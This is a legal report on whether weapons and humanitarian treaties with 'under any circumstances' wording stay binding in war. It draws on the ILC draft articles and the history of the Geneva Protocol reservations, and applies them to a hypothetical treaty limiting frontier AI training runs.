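# "Under any circumstances" clauses that keep weapons treaties binding in war, and their use for frontier AI

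## How war can release a state from a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties concern peacetime business such as trade, shipping or air traffic, and have no clause about war. The drafters of a few weapons and humanitarian treaties, however, expected states to apply them during war. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992 and the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, use "never under any circumstances" in the corresponding promise. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians, use "in all circumstances". This report calls these phrases *absolute wording*.

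A treaty limiting the most advanced AI systems would face the problem that "under any circumstances" clauses address. A government would probably gain most from ignoring such limits during a war, and would look hardest then for a lawful way out of them.

### A promise the enemy has not made

If a state has promised not to use or build a certain weapon, and an enemy that made no such promise attacks it with that weapon, which obligations still bind the state? Ukraine has faced this question over landmines because it joined the Ottawa Convention and Russia did not. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, causing hundreds of civilian deaths and injuries.

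Russia's mine-laying does not by itself release Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention, even if it is unlawful. Ukraine made its promise to the treaty's other parties, including Norway and Colombia, and those states have not laid mines in Ukraine. Russia is not a party, so it cannot break the treaty. It does have duties under the general law of war, and Human Rights Watch considers its mine-laying a violation of the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Many people's first reaction is that Ukraine's promise must lapse, but that reaction rests on reciprocity, the idea that a state's duty lasts only as long as its opponent observes the same duty. To lay mines lawfully, Ukraine needs a legal ground.

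### The basic terms

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making, suspending and ending treaties. It defines a *party* as a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty has entered into force. Signing is often not enough to make a state a party. Ukraine signed the Ottawa Convention in February 1999 and ratified it in May 2005, but became a party only on 1 June 2006. These dates come from *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), a Lieber Institute essay by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry.

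*Withdrawal* is a state's lawful exit from a treaty by notice, and the treaty continues for the other parties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice to leave the Ottawa Convention in 2025. *Suspension* temporarily halts a treaty's operation. The suspending state remains a party, and under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention it must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's later resumption. Ukraine claimed to suspend the Ottawa Convention in a one-sentence notice of July 2025, which appears in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025).

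A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some of its terms for that state. A government that accepted a ban on poison gas "except in reply to a gas attack" would be making a reservation.

A *material breach* is a violation serious enough to let other parties suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines it as either repudiating the treaty without a lawful ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention would commit a material breach by shelling a town with nerve gas, but almost certainly not by submitting a routine declaration a week late.

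*Armed conflict* means armed force between states, or protracted fighting between a government and organised armed groups. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an international armed conflict, and the Colombian government's long war against the FARC guerrillas was a non-international one, or civil war. A night of rioting is not an armed conflict. The definition comes from the Tadić case at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*). For treaty purposes, it also covers occupations and blockades in which no shots are fired.

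### The grounds a state can claim

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty or suspend it only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's rules. But Article 73 leaves open any question about a treaty that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. A government at war can therefore argue that the treaty's terms, the Convention's rules, or the war itself releases it from the treaty.

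A state's simplest argument is that the war itself ended its duty under the treaty, in which case it would not need to give notice or reasons. Caflisch gives commercial treaties as an example of agreements that may lapse or be suspended because of their nature. But in 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, started from the position that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. The argument is weakest for treaties that govern how wars are fought.

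A government may also say that it is still a party to the treaty but joined with a reservation, so its promise never covered the situation it is now in. A state must make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, so a state that is already bound cannot add one after war starts. The argument also fails if the treaty prohibits reservations, as the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines does for every article.

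Withdrawal is formally the most straightforward way out of a treaty, but it takes time. A party that wants to leave the Ottawa Convention must explain its reasons in full to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This rule is a *wartime clause*, a provision on what happens to a treaty's obligations during armed conflict. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

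A state that wants relief sooner, or that intends to resume its obligations later, may try to suspend the treaty. One ground is a material breach by the enemy, which a specially affected party may invoke to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This ground applies only if the violator is also a party, so Ukraine could never use it against Russia, which has not joined the landmine treaty.

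The other ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 62 of the Vienna Convention makes hard to establish. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1941 the United States used similar reasoning, citing armed conflict as the change, to set aside the Load Line Convention, which limits how heavily merchant ships may be laden. The two lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute are sympathetic to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention, yet they accept that the 1941 example hardly fits that treaty, because its drafters had armed conflict in mind. They think a state would need a change much more fundamental than the outbreak of war.

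Finally, a government may accept a treaty in full but deny that the treaty covers the kind of conflict it is fighting. EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* notes that all states are now parties to the Geneva Conventions, so no state can argue that it never joined. But most of the Conventions' rules are for wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes Article 3, which is common to all four Conventions, as the only provision that binds worldwide in every civil war (ICRC's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016)). A government fighting insurgents can therefore comply with the prisoner-of-war convention and still refuse prisoner-of-war status to captured rebels.

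Invoking one of these grounds does not settle whether a state is released from a treaty. A state that invokes a ground under the Vienna Convention must notify the other parties, who normally have at least three months to object. If one objects, the states concerned must seek a peaceful settlement. Under Article 43 of the convention, even a state that leaves a treaty lawfully keeps any duty that also exists outside that treaty. For example, a state that left the Ottawa Convention would still have to obey the general ban on indiscriminate weapons.

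### The four texts

For the chemical ban, the table follows the text in *Article I General Obligations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The dates of the biological ban come from *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. That page paraphrases Article I with "under any circumstances" where the treaty has "in any circumstances", which seems to make no legal difference.

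| Provision | Dates | Operative words | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Opened for signature 10 April 1972; in force 26 March 1975 | "undertakes never in any circumstances" | Developing, producing, stockpiling, otherwise acquiring or retaining biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Adopted 3 September 1992; in force 29 April 1997 | "undertakes never under any circumstances" | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons; military preparations to use them; helping anyone else to do these things |
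| Ottawa Convention, Article 1 | Adopted 18 September 1997; in force 1 March 1999 | "undertakes never under any circumstances" | Using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining or transferring anti-personnel mines; helping anyone else to do these things |
| Geneva Conventions, common Article 1 | 12 August 1949 | "undertake to respect and to ensure respect […] in all circumstances" | Everything the Conventions require, including the treatment of the wounded, prisoners and civilians |

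The "under any circumstances" wording in the three weapons treaties applies only to the acts listed after it. The Biological Weapons Convention's list does not include use. UNODA describes the Convention as a supplement to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had already prohibited use but nothing else. The chemical and landmine treaties put the duty to destroy existing weapons in a separate paragraph that lacks the phrase. The landmine treaty, the Ottawa Convention, also lets a state that cannot clear its minefields within ten years ask the other parties for up to ten more. Its drafters seem to have thought that a state can always refrain from laying mines but may lack the money, equipment or access to clear them.

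Absolute wording fixes when a duty applies, but it does not by itself settle whether a state may leave the treaty. The Ottawa Convention has "never under any circumstances" in Article 1 and a right of withdrawal in Article 20. *Article I*, from the OPCW (the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention), includes an outline showing that this treaty has the same combination, with withdrawal in Article XVI. If the phrase already ruled out leaving, those withdrawal articles would have no effect. A party is bound in peace and war for as long as it remains a party, and other clauses determine how long that is.

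Suspension is less clear-cut because the Ottawa Convention does not mention it. Human Rights Watch argues that a state that accepted a ban "under any circumstances" must have foreseen that it might one day be at war, and so cannot later call war an unforeseen change. This is a good argument against a state that cites only the fact of war, but a weaker one against a state that says it did not foresee the kind of war that occurred. It is also an inference, and drafters who wanted to rule out wartime suspension could have done so explicitly.

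### Frontier AI and the obligations a treaty might contain

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the large training runs that produce them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise documents and answer scientific questions, while an older program may only read X-rays. A developer trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. The chips adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its output fits patterns in a vast body of text, images and other data. The finished model is a file that an operator can copy. The same copy can be used by a hospital or by an army's planning staff, whereas an anti-personnel mine has no comparable civilian use.

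A treaty on frontier AI might contain a *compute threshold*, a limit on the total number of computing operations used in a training run. The total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days come to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a limit of 10²⁵ would forbid that run and a limit of 10²⁶ would allow it. The treaty might also limit deployment, meaning what states and companies may do with a finished model. For example, a party might promise not to connect certain models to weapons, or not to publish their parameters. Parties might also have to report their large data centres and planned training runs to one another or to an international body, and outside inspectors could check those reports on site.

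A compute threshold or a deployment limit requires a state to refrain from something, as does the first paragraph of each weapons ban. Reporting and inspection are harder for a state at war to accept, because it would have to reveal the location and workings of sites that its enemy might want to bomb. The Ottawa Convention offers a rough parallel. Its parties can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts to a state whose compliance is in doubt, on at least 72 hours' notice. The host may make arrangements to protect sensitive equipment and information, and must keep the mission safe "to the maximum extent possible", though only on territory it controls. The article on these missions contains no absolute wording.

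## The default rule when a treaty meets a war

When a treaty has no wartime clause, a rule from outside the treaty has to settle whether it still binds states that are fighting each other. The Vienna Convention does not supply that rule. The International Law Commission, which prepared the Convention's text, concluded in 1963 that it could not study the effect of war on treaties without also studying the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. An invader, for instance, might not deserve the same freedom to drop a treaty as the state it has invaded. The Commission did not want to address those rules in a general code on treaties, and governments at the Vienna Conference later added Article 73 to state that the Convention leaves the question open.

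The International Law Commission took up the effects of war on treaties again in 2004 and finished in 2011 with 18 articles, an annex and a long commentary. *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), or the *ILC articles*, is the nearest thing to a default rule. Article 3 gives the general principle, and Articles 4 to 7 set out a test. A lawyer first looks for a wartime clause, then interprets the rest of the treaty, and considers the nature of the treaty and of the war only if the text gives no clear answer.

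### War alone does not end a treaty

Under Article 3, war does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. This holds between two states at war with each other and between a state at war and a state at peace. The Commission based the article on a resolution of the Institute of International Law (1985), a private association of scholars. The resolution described state practice on the subject as "not uniform".

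Courts once took a broader view of which treaties war ends. In 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" that lose their force at the first hostility. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1823, saying that war could at most suspend a treaty that the parties meant to be permanent and to deal with war as well as peace. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) the same court thought it was fairly well agreed that boundary treaties and rules for the conduct of war survive, while war annuls treaties of alliance and friendship. The International Law Commission reads the modern cases as narrower still, with war ending only "political" treaties, treaties incompatible with hostilities, and treaties incompatible with national policy in wartime. These exceptions could still cover many arms control treaties, because a treaty that limits weapons is political in any ordinary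 sense of the word, and a government at war largely decides for itself what its wartime policy is.

Article 3 establishes that war does not by itself end a treaty, but it creates no presumption that treaties continue. The Commission considered adding one and decided against it. Its members doubted that such a presumption would reflect the law as it stood. They would also have had to reverse the text and list the situations in which treaties do not continue, and readers might have drawn unintended conclusions from whatever the list left out. The Commission thought it could provide enough stability by removing any assumption that war ends treaties and adding some indications of which ones last.

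The difference matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under a presumption of continuity, a state that wanted to be free of a treaty would remain bound unless it could show a good reason. Under Article 3, neither the existence of the war nor the existence of the treaty is enough to settle the dispute.

### Reading the treaty, then looking at the war

Article 4 gives priority to a treaty's own provisions on how it operates during armed conflict. Such provisions can keep the treaty in force or restrict it. The 1922 statute on international waterways, for example, continues in wartime only so far as the rights and duties of states at war and neutral states permit. A provision may also cover a single point, such as the Ottawa Convention's rule on withdrawal during a conflict. The Commission considered limiting Article 4 to treaties that "expressly" address war but decided against it, because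 members thought the word was redundant and knew of treaties that continue by implication.

If the treaty has no such clause, or the clause is inconclusive, Article 5 applies the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. These are chiefly Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, which give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, with the drafting records as a secondary aid. Some governments wanted Article 5 to mention the intention of the parties. The Commission left this out, partly because drafters rarely indicate what they intended about war. It observed that drafters who do indicate their intention will most likely have done so in the treaty itself, which it called "a practice worth encouraging".

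Article 6 applies when the treaty's text gives no answer. The factors it lists include the treaty's subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties. They also include the war's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement. The list is open-ended and unranked. Caflisch, the Commission's special rapporteur for the final stage of the articles, gives the example of an air transport agreement, which might keep operating away from the fighting. He also thinks that a large number of parties outside the conflict may count in favour of a treaty's survival.

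The factors can be applied to many kinds of treaties and wars, but they make outcomes hard to predict. The same treaty could stay in force during a border clash but not during a general war. This is a problem for arms control, because the parties would most want a weapons limit to hold in a general war.

### The annex and the missing category

Article 7 helps with one of these factors, the treaty's subject matter. It refers to an annexed list of treaties whose subject matter implies that they continue, "in whole or in part", during armed conflict. The twelve categories are:

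- the law of armed conflict, including humanitarian law
- permanent regimes and rights, including boundaries
- multilateral law-making treaties
- international criminal justice
- friendship, commerce and navigation, and private rights
- human rights
- protection of the environment
- international watercourses
- aquifers
- the founding treaties of international organisations
- peaceful settlement of disputes
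- diplomatic and consular relations

A place on the list creates only a rebuttable presumption. The International Law Commission (2011) called these presumptions "weak and rebuttable" in a July 2011 draft of its commentary, but dropped "weak" from the final version. It admits that state practice is unusually hard to identify in this field and that it relied particularly on US practice.

Arms control and disarmament do not appear on the list, so a weapons treaty has to qualify under another heading. The most promising is the law of armed conflict, which the International Law Commission reads broadly enough to include treaties that do not mention war. A treaty that forbids the *use* of a weapon belongs there because it regulates how states fight. A treaty that only limits what states build or store is harder to place, because its duties apply mostly in peacetime.

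The next candidate is multilateral law-making treaties. The commentary borrows the British jurist Arnold McNair's definition of these as treaties that make rules for the parties' future conduct "without creating an international regime, status, or system". That last condition is a problem for any arms control treaty with an inspectorate. The supporting evidence also fits arms control poorly, because it consists largely of government statements after the Second World War about technical or non-political treaties. Britain's examples were air navigation, post and telegraphs. Even for those treaties, the US State Department's legal adviser wrote in 1948 that the war had ended or suspended their execution between enemies, though they generally stayed in force between other parties. Postal and telegraph treaties can still be useful on that basis, but a weapons limit loses most of its purpose if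 it stops operating between enemies.

The July draft contained more direct evidence, which the Commission left out of the final commentary. In 1963 the General Counsel of the US Defense Department concluded that the new Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would not forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war. He wrote that treaties outlawing a weapon in wartime normally state expressly that they apply then, because war might otherwise suspend or annul them, and that the test ban had no such language. He was one government's lawyer interpreting a treaty about testing, and he was considering whether it covered wartime use, not whether the ban on tests would survive a war. His opinion is still useful evidence of how a defence ministry is likely to interpret a weapons treaty that doesn't say whether it applies in war.

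### Notice, partial suspension and self-defence

Article 9 adapts the Vienna Convention's procedure of notice and objection to wartime. A notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, and they may object within a "reasonable time". The Commission thought a fixed deadline unrealistic in wartime, but feared that having no limit would cause disputes. If nobody objects, the state may terminate, withdraw from or suspend the treaty, as its notice proposed. If someone does, the question stays open until the states concerned settle it, for example by negotiation, arbitration or a court case. A state that sends no notice remains bound by the treaty, so the ILC articles favour continuity in this limited, procedural sense.

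Two other provisions limit what a state gains from a successful claim. Article 10 repeats the Vienna Convention's rule that a state remains bound by duties that exist independently of the treaty. Under Article 11, a suspension normally affects the whole treaty. A state may set aside some clauses and keep the rest only if the clauses can operate separately, if they were not an essential reason the other parties accepted the treaty, and if keeping the rest in force would not be unjust. The Commission's example is a treaty on international criminal trials, whose clauses on handing over suspects might stop operating during a war while the others continue.

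Article 14, which matters more for weapons treaties, allows a state that is lawfully defending itself to suspend a treaty, wholly or partly, to the extent that the treaty's operation is incompatible with self-defence. Without this rule, an aggressor could invade in breach of the UN Charter and then insist that its victim fully observe every treaty between them. The rule permits suspension but not termination, and it does not apply in civil wars. The Commission mainly had in mind treaties between the aggressor and the victim, but it did not exclude treaties with third states. Most importantly, the right to suspend does not override provisions that states wrote to apply in armed conflict, such as those of the Geneva Conventions.

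Article 15 sets the corresponding rule for the aggressor, which may not end or suspend a treaty because of its own war if doing so would benefit it. In practice, this rule depends on the UN Security Council identifying the aggressor, a decision any of its five permanent members can veto.

### What governments made of the articles

The ILC articles are not a treaty and do not bind states on their own. According to the International Law Commission's guide to its work, the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments in 2011, and did so again in 2014. In 2017 it invited states to use them as a reference and postponed further discussion to "an appropriate time". The Commission had recommended that the Assembly consider a convention at a later stage, but few governments showed much interest in one.

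An article therefore has legal force only so far as it reflects customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Singapore's Mission to the UN (2017) classed Articles 2, 5, 6 and 7 and the annex, but not Articles 3 and 4, as "progressive development", or proposals for what the law should become. Articles 3 and 4 are also the least demanding parts of the test, and El Salvador praised Article 3 as a codification of existing law. The United States supported the articles as guidance but opposed a convention. Its delegate, Simonoff (2017), said in *Statement by the United States of America* that they reflected the continuity of treaty obligations "when reasonable", which leaves considerable discretion to whoever decides what is reasonable.

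The annex, a list of treaty types, drew the most persistent criticism. It had been difficult inside the Commission too. Caflisch (2011), in *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, recalled that the drafting committee had left the question of a list open the year before. According to the United Nations' summary of the 2014 debate, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, several delegations preferred general criteria to a list, and some wanted to delete the list or move it to the commentary. Some also asked for a stated presumption of continuity, which the Commission had declined to write.

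States raised the same complaints again in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict*. Israel, and Algeria on behalf of the African states, asked for criteria. Russia had doubts about the list, and Saudi Arabia thought it was so broad that treaties were difficult to classify. Malaysia found two categories particularly unclear, one of which was multilateral law-making treaties. A treaty on weapons or AI that does not regulate fighting would probably have to rely on that category.

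### The Chemical Weapons Convention through the test

Suppose two parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention go to war, and the losing side wants to fill artillery shells with nerve agent. Under Article 3, the war does not release it from the treaty. The next question is whether "never under any circumstances" counts as a provision on how the treaty operates in armed conflict, since the phrase does not mention war.

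It very probably does. The Commission chose not to require express words, and its commentary cites the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes embassy archives inviolable "at any time". The conference that wrote the convention added this phrase to make clear that the protection continues during armed conflict. "Under any circumstances" is at least as broad. The chemical ban also covers using the weapons and making military preparations to use them, which states mostly do in or just before a war.

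Even if Article 4 required a treaty to mention war, this one would still bind in war under Article 5, because war is a circumstance and the text excludes none. Articles 6 and 7 support the same conclusion, since nearly every state is a party and the ban on use falls within the law of armed conflict. The losing state could not rely on self-defence under Article 14 either, because the ban is meant to apply in armed conflict.

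The Convention's duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors are less secure, because the absolute wording does not cover them. If the same government refused inspectors entry to a chemical plant near the front, its lawyers could cite the intensity of the war under Article 6, or try to separate the inspection clauses from the rest of the treaty under Article 11. The other parties would reply that they accepted the ban because inspectors could verify it. It is unclear which side would win, even though the treaty has some of the strongest wording available.

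### An AI training treaty that is silent on war

A hypothetical treaty among thirty states forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Each party must report its large data centres and admit inspectors. The treaty has no wartime clause and no absolute wording such as "under any circumstances". One party, state A, invades another, state B, and B's government wants to train a model above that limit to defend its networks and plan its operations.

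Article 3 prevents B from treating the treaty as dead just because war has begun, and Article 4 helps neither side. Under Article 5, the result is uncertain. The other parties can argue that a limit with no exceptions applies at all times. B can reply that the inspection system was designed for peaceful relations, and that states which want a weapons limit to hold in war normally say so, as the Pentagon's lawyer observed in 1963. Much then depends on the treaty's purpose. The limit should stand if the parties wanted to stop anyone from building a system that people could not control, because that danger is the same in wartime. If they wanted to keep two rivals from racing each other, the invasion has arguably defeated that purpose already. A negotiated preamble could easily mention both aims.

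Article 6 does not resolve the disagreement. The 28 parties at peace are a reason to keep the treaty in force, but that reason would not apply if A and B were the only parties. The length of the war matters too. B would have little reason to start a large training run during a four-day border clash, but strong reason to do so during a long war for national survival.

The annex offers no secure category either. A limit on training models fits poorly under the law of armed conflict, because training is not a method of fighting. A rule against connecting models to weapons would fit better. The agreement would have trouble meeting McNair's condition for law-making treaties, because an inspectorate looks very much like an international regime. If the treaty founds an inspection agency, the heading for international organisations would help to preserve the agency, but it is a stretch to say that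 the heading also preserves the limit on training.

B has its best argument under Article 14, because it is the victim of an invasion and the treaty was not plainly written for wartime. B must show that the limit is *incompatible* with self-defence. That could mean that B cannot defend itself without the larger model, or only that the model would help a great deal, and the commentary gives no test for deciding which. The International Law Commission quotes a passage from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that gives B some support. The Court asked whether environmental treaties imposed "obligations of total restraint during military conflict", and it did not believe that states had meant those treaties to take away their right of self-defence. B would argue the same about a limit on computing.

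A suspension by B would also affect states other than A. B cannot exceed the limit towards A alone, because any training run above 10²⁶ operations also exceeds it towards the other 28 states. B would therefore have to justify suspending the treaty with states that have done it no harm, a case that the Commission thought less likely but did not rule out. If those states objected, the legal question would remain open during negotiation or litigation, quite possibly for longer than the training run.

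Article 10 would do little to restrain B in the meantime. A state that escaped the Chemical Weapons Convention would still have to observe the Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas if it had joined the Protocol, but no comparable general rule of international law limits the size of a training run. Under Article 13, a treaty that a state suspended because of the factors in Article 6 can resume once the conflict ends. B would presumably come under the limit again, though it would still have the model.

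## From a right to retaliate in 1925 to unconditional bans on biological and chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol applies only in war, so the outbreak of war could hardly suspend it. But many states promised not to use gas only on the condition that their enemies didn't use it either, so they could still be released from the promise during a war. Governments didn't agree on texts that removed this exception for both biological and chemical weapons until 1992.

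### A promise about use, made to the other parties

The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol accept a ban on using poison gas in war, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this wording as a contract that stops applying when one side breaks it, so a state attacked with gas may reply with gas. He also concludes that the Protocol does not restrain a state whose enemy never joined, because the parties made their promises to one another.

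The delegates who met in Geneva in May 1925 came to discuss the international arms trade, and the United States proposed that they ban exports of poison gas. Poland wanted the same rules for biological weapons. Several delegates objected that an export ban would favour countries with a chemical industry, which could go on making gas while other countries lost their supply. General de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a promise by all states not to use gas. Delegates also worried about Russia's absence, because a powerful state outside the agreement would keep a weapon that the treaty's members had given up. A revised American draft combined a ban on trade with a ban on use that bound the signatories "as between themselves". The final Protocol kept only the ban on use.

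The Protocol does not restrict manufacture either, so every party stayed free to make and store the weapons it had promised not to use. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had concluded that limits on peacetime production would not stop states from using gas in war. The French delegate René Viviani, however, argued that year that nobcould prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses.

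### The two standard reservations

Many governments wrote their understanding of the bargain into a reservation when they joined. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, describes states that declared themselves free if their enemies, or their enemies' allies, failed to respect the ban. France's reservation of May 1926 is an early example, and NTI summarises its two parts:

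- France is bound only towards other parties to the Protocol.
- France is released towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, do not observe the Protocol.

The first part mostly repeats the words "as between themselves", but the second goes further by holding one state responsible for another's conduct.

Suppose that state X has made both reservations and is fighting Y and Z, which are allies, and that all three are parties to the Protocol. Z shells X's trenches with mustard gas. This releases X from its obligation to Z, because Z's own forces broke the Protocol, and from its obligation to Y, because Y is Z's ally. X may now use gas against Y's soldiers, even though Y has no gas and has never used any.

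The usual wording is broad in other ways too. A gas attack by Z on a fourth party would be enough to release X, even if Z had not attacked X. The wording releases X from the whole Protocol, so X could answer gas with anthrax. X also decides for itself whether Z used gas, since the Protocol has no system of verification. A government looking for an excuse could rely on a doubtful report from the front.

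If Z had never joined the Protocol, X would have no obligation to Z under the first reservation but would still be bound towards Y. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), from the Stockholm peace research institute, lists broader reservations by some states, which kept a right to use these weapons against any coalition that included a non-party. With such a reservation, X could use gas against both Y and Z before either had used it.

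Zanders thinks that states added the second reservation to emphasise that the Protocol was already a contract that lapsed on breach. A cautious government lawyer might also have doubted that a one-page text settled this. Nothing in that text releases a state from its promise to one country because of what another has done, so the reservations both made the right to retaliate explicit and extended it to such cases.

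NTI concludes that the reservations and the contractual text together turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. Such an agreement gives states a reason to keep the weapons, because an army can retaliate with gas only if it has some. The Protocol did not limit how much gas an army could have.

### Moving the biological ban back to the laboratory

By the early 1970s the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons. SIPRI traces the decision to a policy review commissioned by the President, which also led him to renounce the first use of chemical weapons and to seek ratification of the Geneva Protocol. The United States still kept the option of retaliating with chemical weapons, and when it ratified the Protocol in 1975, its reservation covered only those weapons.

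The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes the approach that Viviani had thought impractical for gas. Its parties promise "never in any circumstances" to make or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the test is one of purpose, vaccine research is still allowed. The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The last three words show that the drafters had war in mind.

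A state that keeps this promise has no biological weapons to retaliate with. Zanders adds that each party commits itself separately under the Convention, so the ban still binds it whatever any other state does. If Z released plague bacteria over X's cities, X would still be barred from producing any.

When governments reviewed the Convention in 1996, they disagreed about why Article I does not mention use, according to the chairman's summary in the BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*. Some delegations said that the drafters had no need to repeat the Geneva Protocol's ban. This fits Article VIII of the Convention, reproduced by the ICRC, under which nothing in the Convention limits or detracts from duties under the Protocol. Other delegations thought the omission had been a flaw from the start. One delegation suggested that it might be connected to the Protocol reservations.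 If some states had wanted to keep a right to retaliate with biological weapons, leaving out "use" would have avoided a direct conflict with that right. Citing the negotiating records, the same delegation doubted whether the Convention banned use at all.

Because of this omission, a state that joined the Convention but kept its retaliation reservation had promised never to possess biological weapons without expressly giving up its claimed right to use them in reply to an attack. In practice it could hardly use them lawfully, because it would first have to make, buy or capture them, and each of these is a way of acquiring them. Even a laboratory with a legitimate stock of anthrax for vaccine work would lose the peaceful justification for keeping it once the army planned to spray it on an enemy. Keeping the reservation was still awkward, because it suggested that the government saw some future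 need for weapons it had promised never to possess.

### The 1996 understanding on use

Iran proposed to close the gap by amending Article I and the Convention's title to mention use. Supporters argued that the drafters must have expected the Convention to need amendments, since it has an article on them. They also thought states should have little difficulty accepting an amendment that only spelled out what the treaty already implied.

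Opponents worried that amending one article could open the others to changes that weakened them, and that national parliaments would have to ratify the amendment. The most serious objection was that the amendment might divide the parties, because states that did not accept an express ban on use would appear to condone it. This could have weakened the ban for those states. Many delegations preferred to state the ban on use in the conference's final declaration and recommended wording from South Africa.

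The conference took this second course. In its *Final Document* (BWC Review Conference, 1996), it reaffirmed that a party's use of biological agents or toxins for anything other than peaceful purposes, "in any way and under any circumstances", is "effectively a violation of Article I". Dando and Pearson (2016), in *The Fourth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, count this among the meeting's successes. The conference also noted that the Convention "applies at all times". Iran's proposal went to the governments that look after the treaty, which were to ask the other parties for their views. It was not adopted, and Article I still omits the word "use".

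The declaration did not change the treaty's text, but it affects how lawyers interpret it, because under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention an interpreter takes account of later agreements between the parties about what their treaty means. It has one advantage over an amendment, which would create a new duty only for the parties that ratified it, in that it offers a single reading for all parties. Its weakness is the word "effectively". The conference inferred the ban on use from the ban on possession, so a government could still argue that it never promised not to use the weapons. That argument would be weak, because a government has to possess the weapons to use them, and the treaty bans possession.

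### What happened to the old reservations

The 1996 conference also declared that reservations keeping a right to retaliate, "even conditional", were "totally incompatible" with the absolute ban on biological weapons, and it called on the states concerned to withdraw them. For example, X's reservation to the Protocol lets it answer germ warfare with germ warfare, but X cannot prepare or carry out that reply without breaking the Convention.

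Some governments had seen the problem much earlier. Ireland withdrew its reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol effective 10 February 1972, according to the United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1972), two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Many other states withdrew theirs after the biological and chemical weapons treaties. The UN General Assembly was still asking the remaining states to do so in its resolution *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004).

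NTI names 23 states that still hold reservations, including China, India, Israel, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The figure is approximate because NTI does not present its list as complete and stopped updating the page in April 2026. Parts of the page may already have been out of date by then, since it gives 143 parties to the Protocol, whereas Zanders counts 146 in April 2025. The newest parties, Honduras in 2025 and Andorra in 2026, both joined without reservations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*.

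Former colonies make reservations to the Protocol hard to count. SIPRI explains that a state that took over the Protocol from its former ruler at independence could inherit that ruler's reservation without stating one itself. A country that left the British or French empire before the ruling power changed position may therefore hold an "implicit" right to retaliate that its own government has never discussed.

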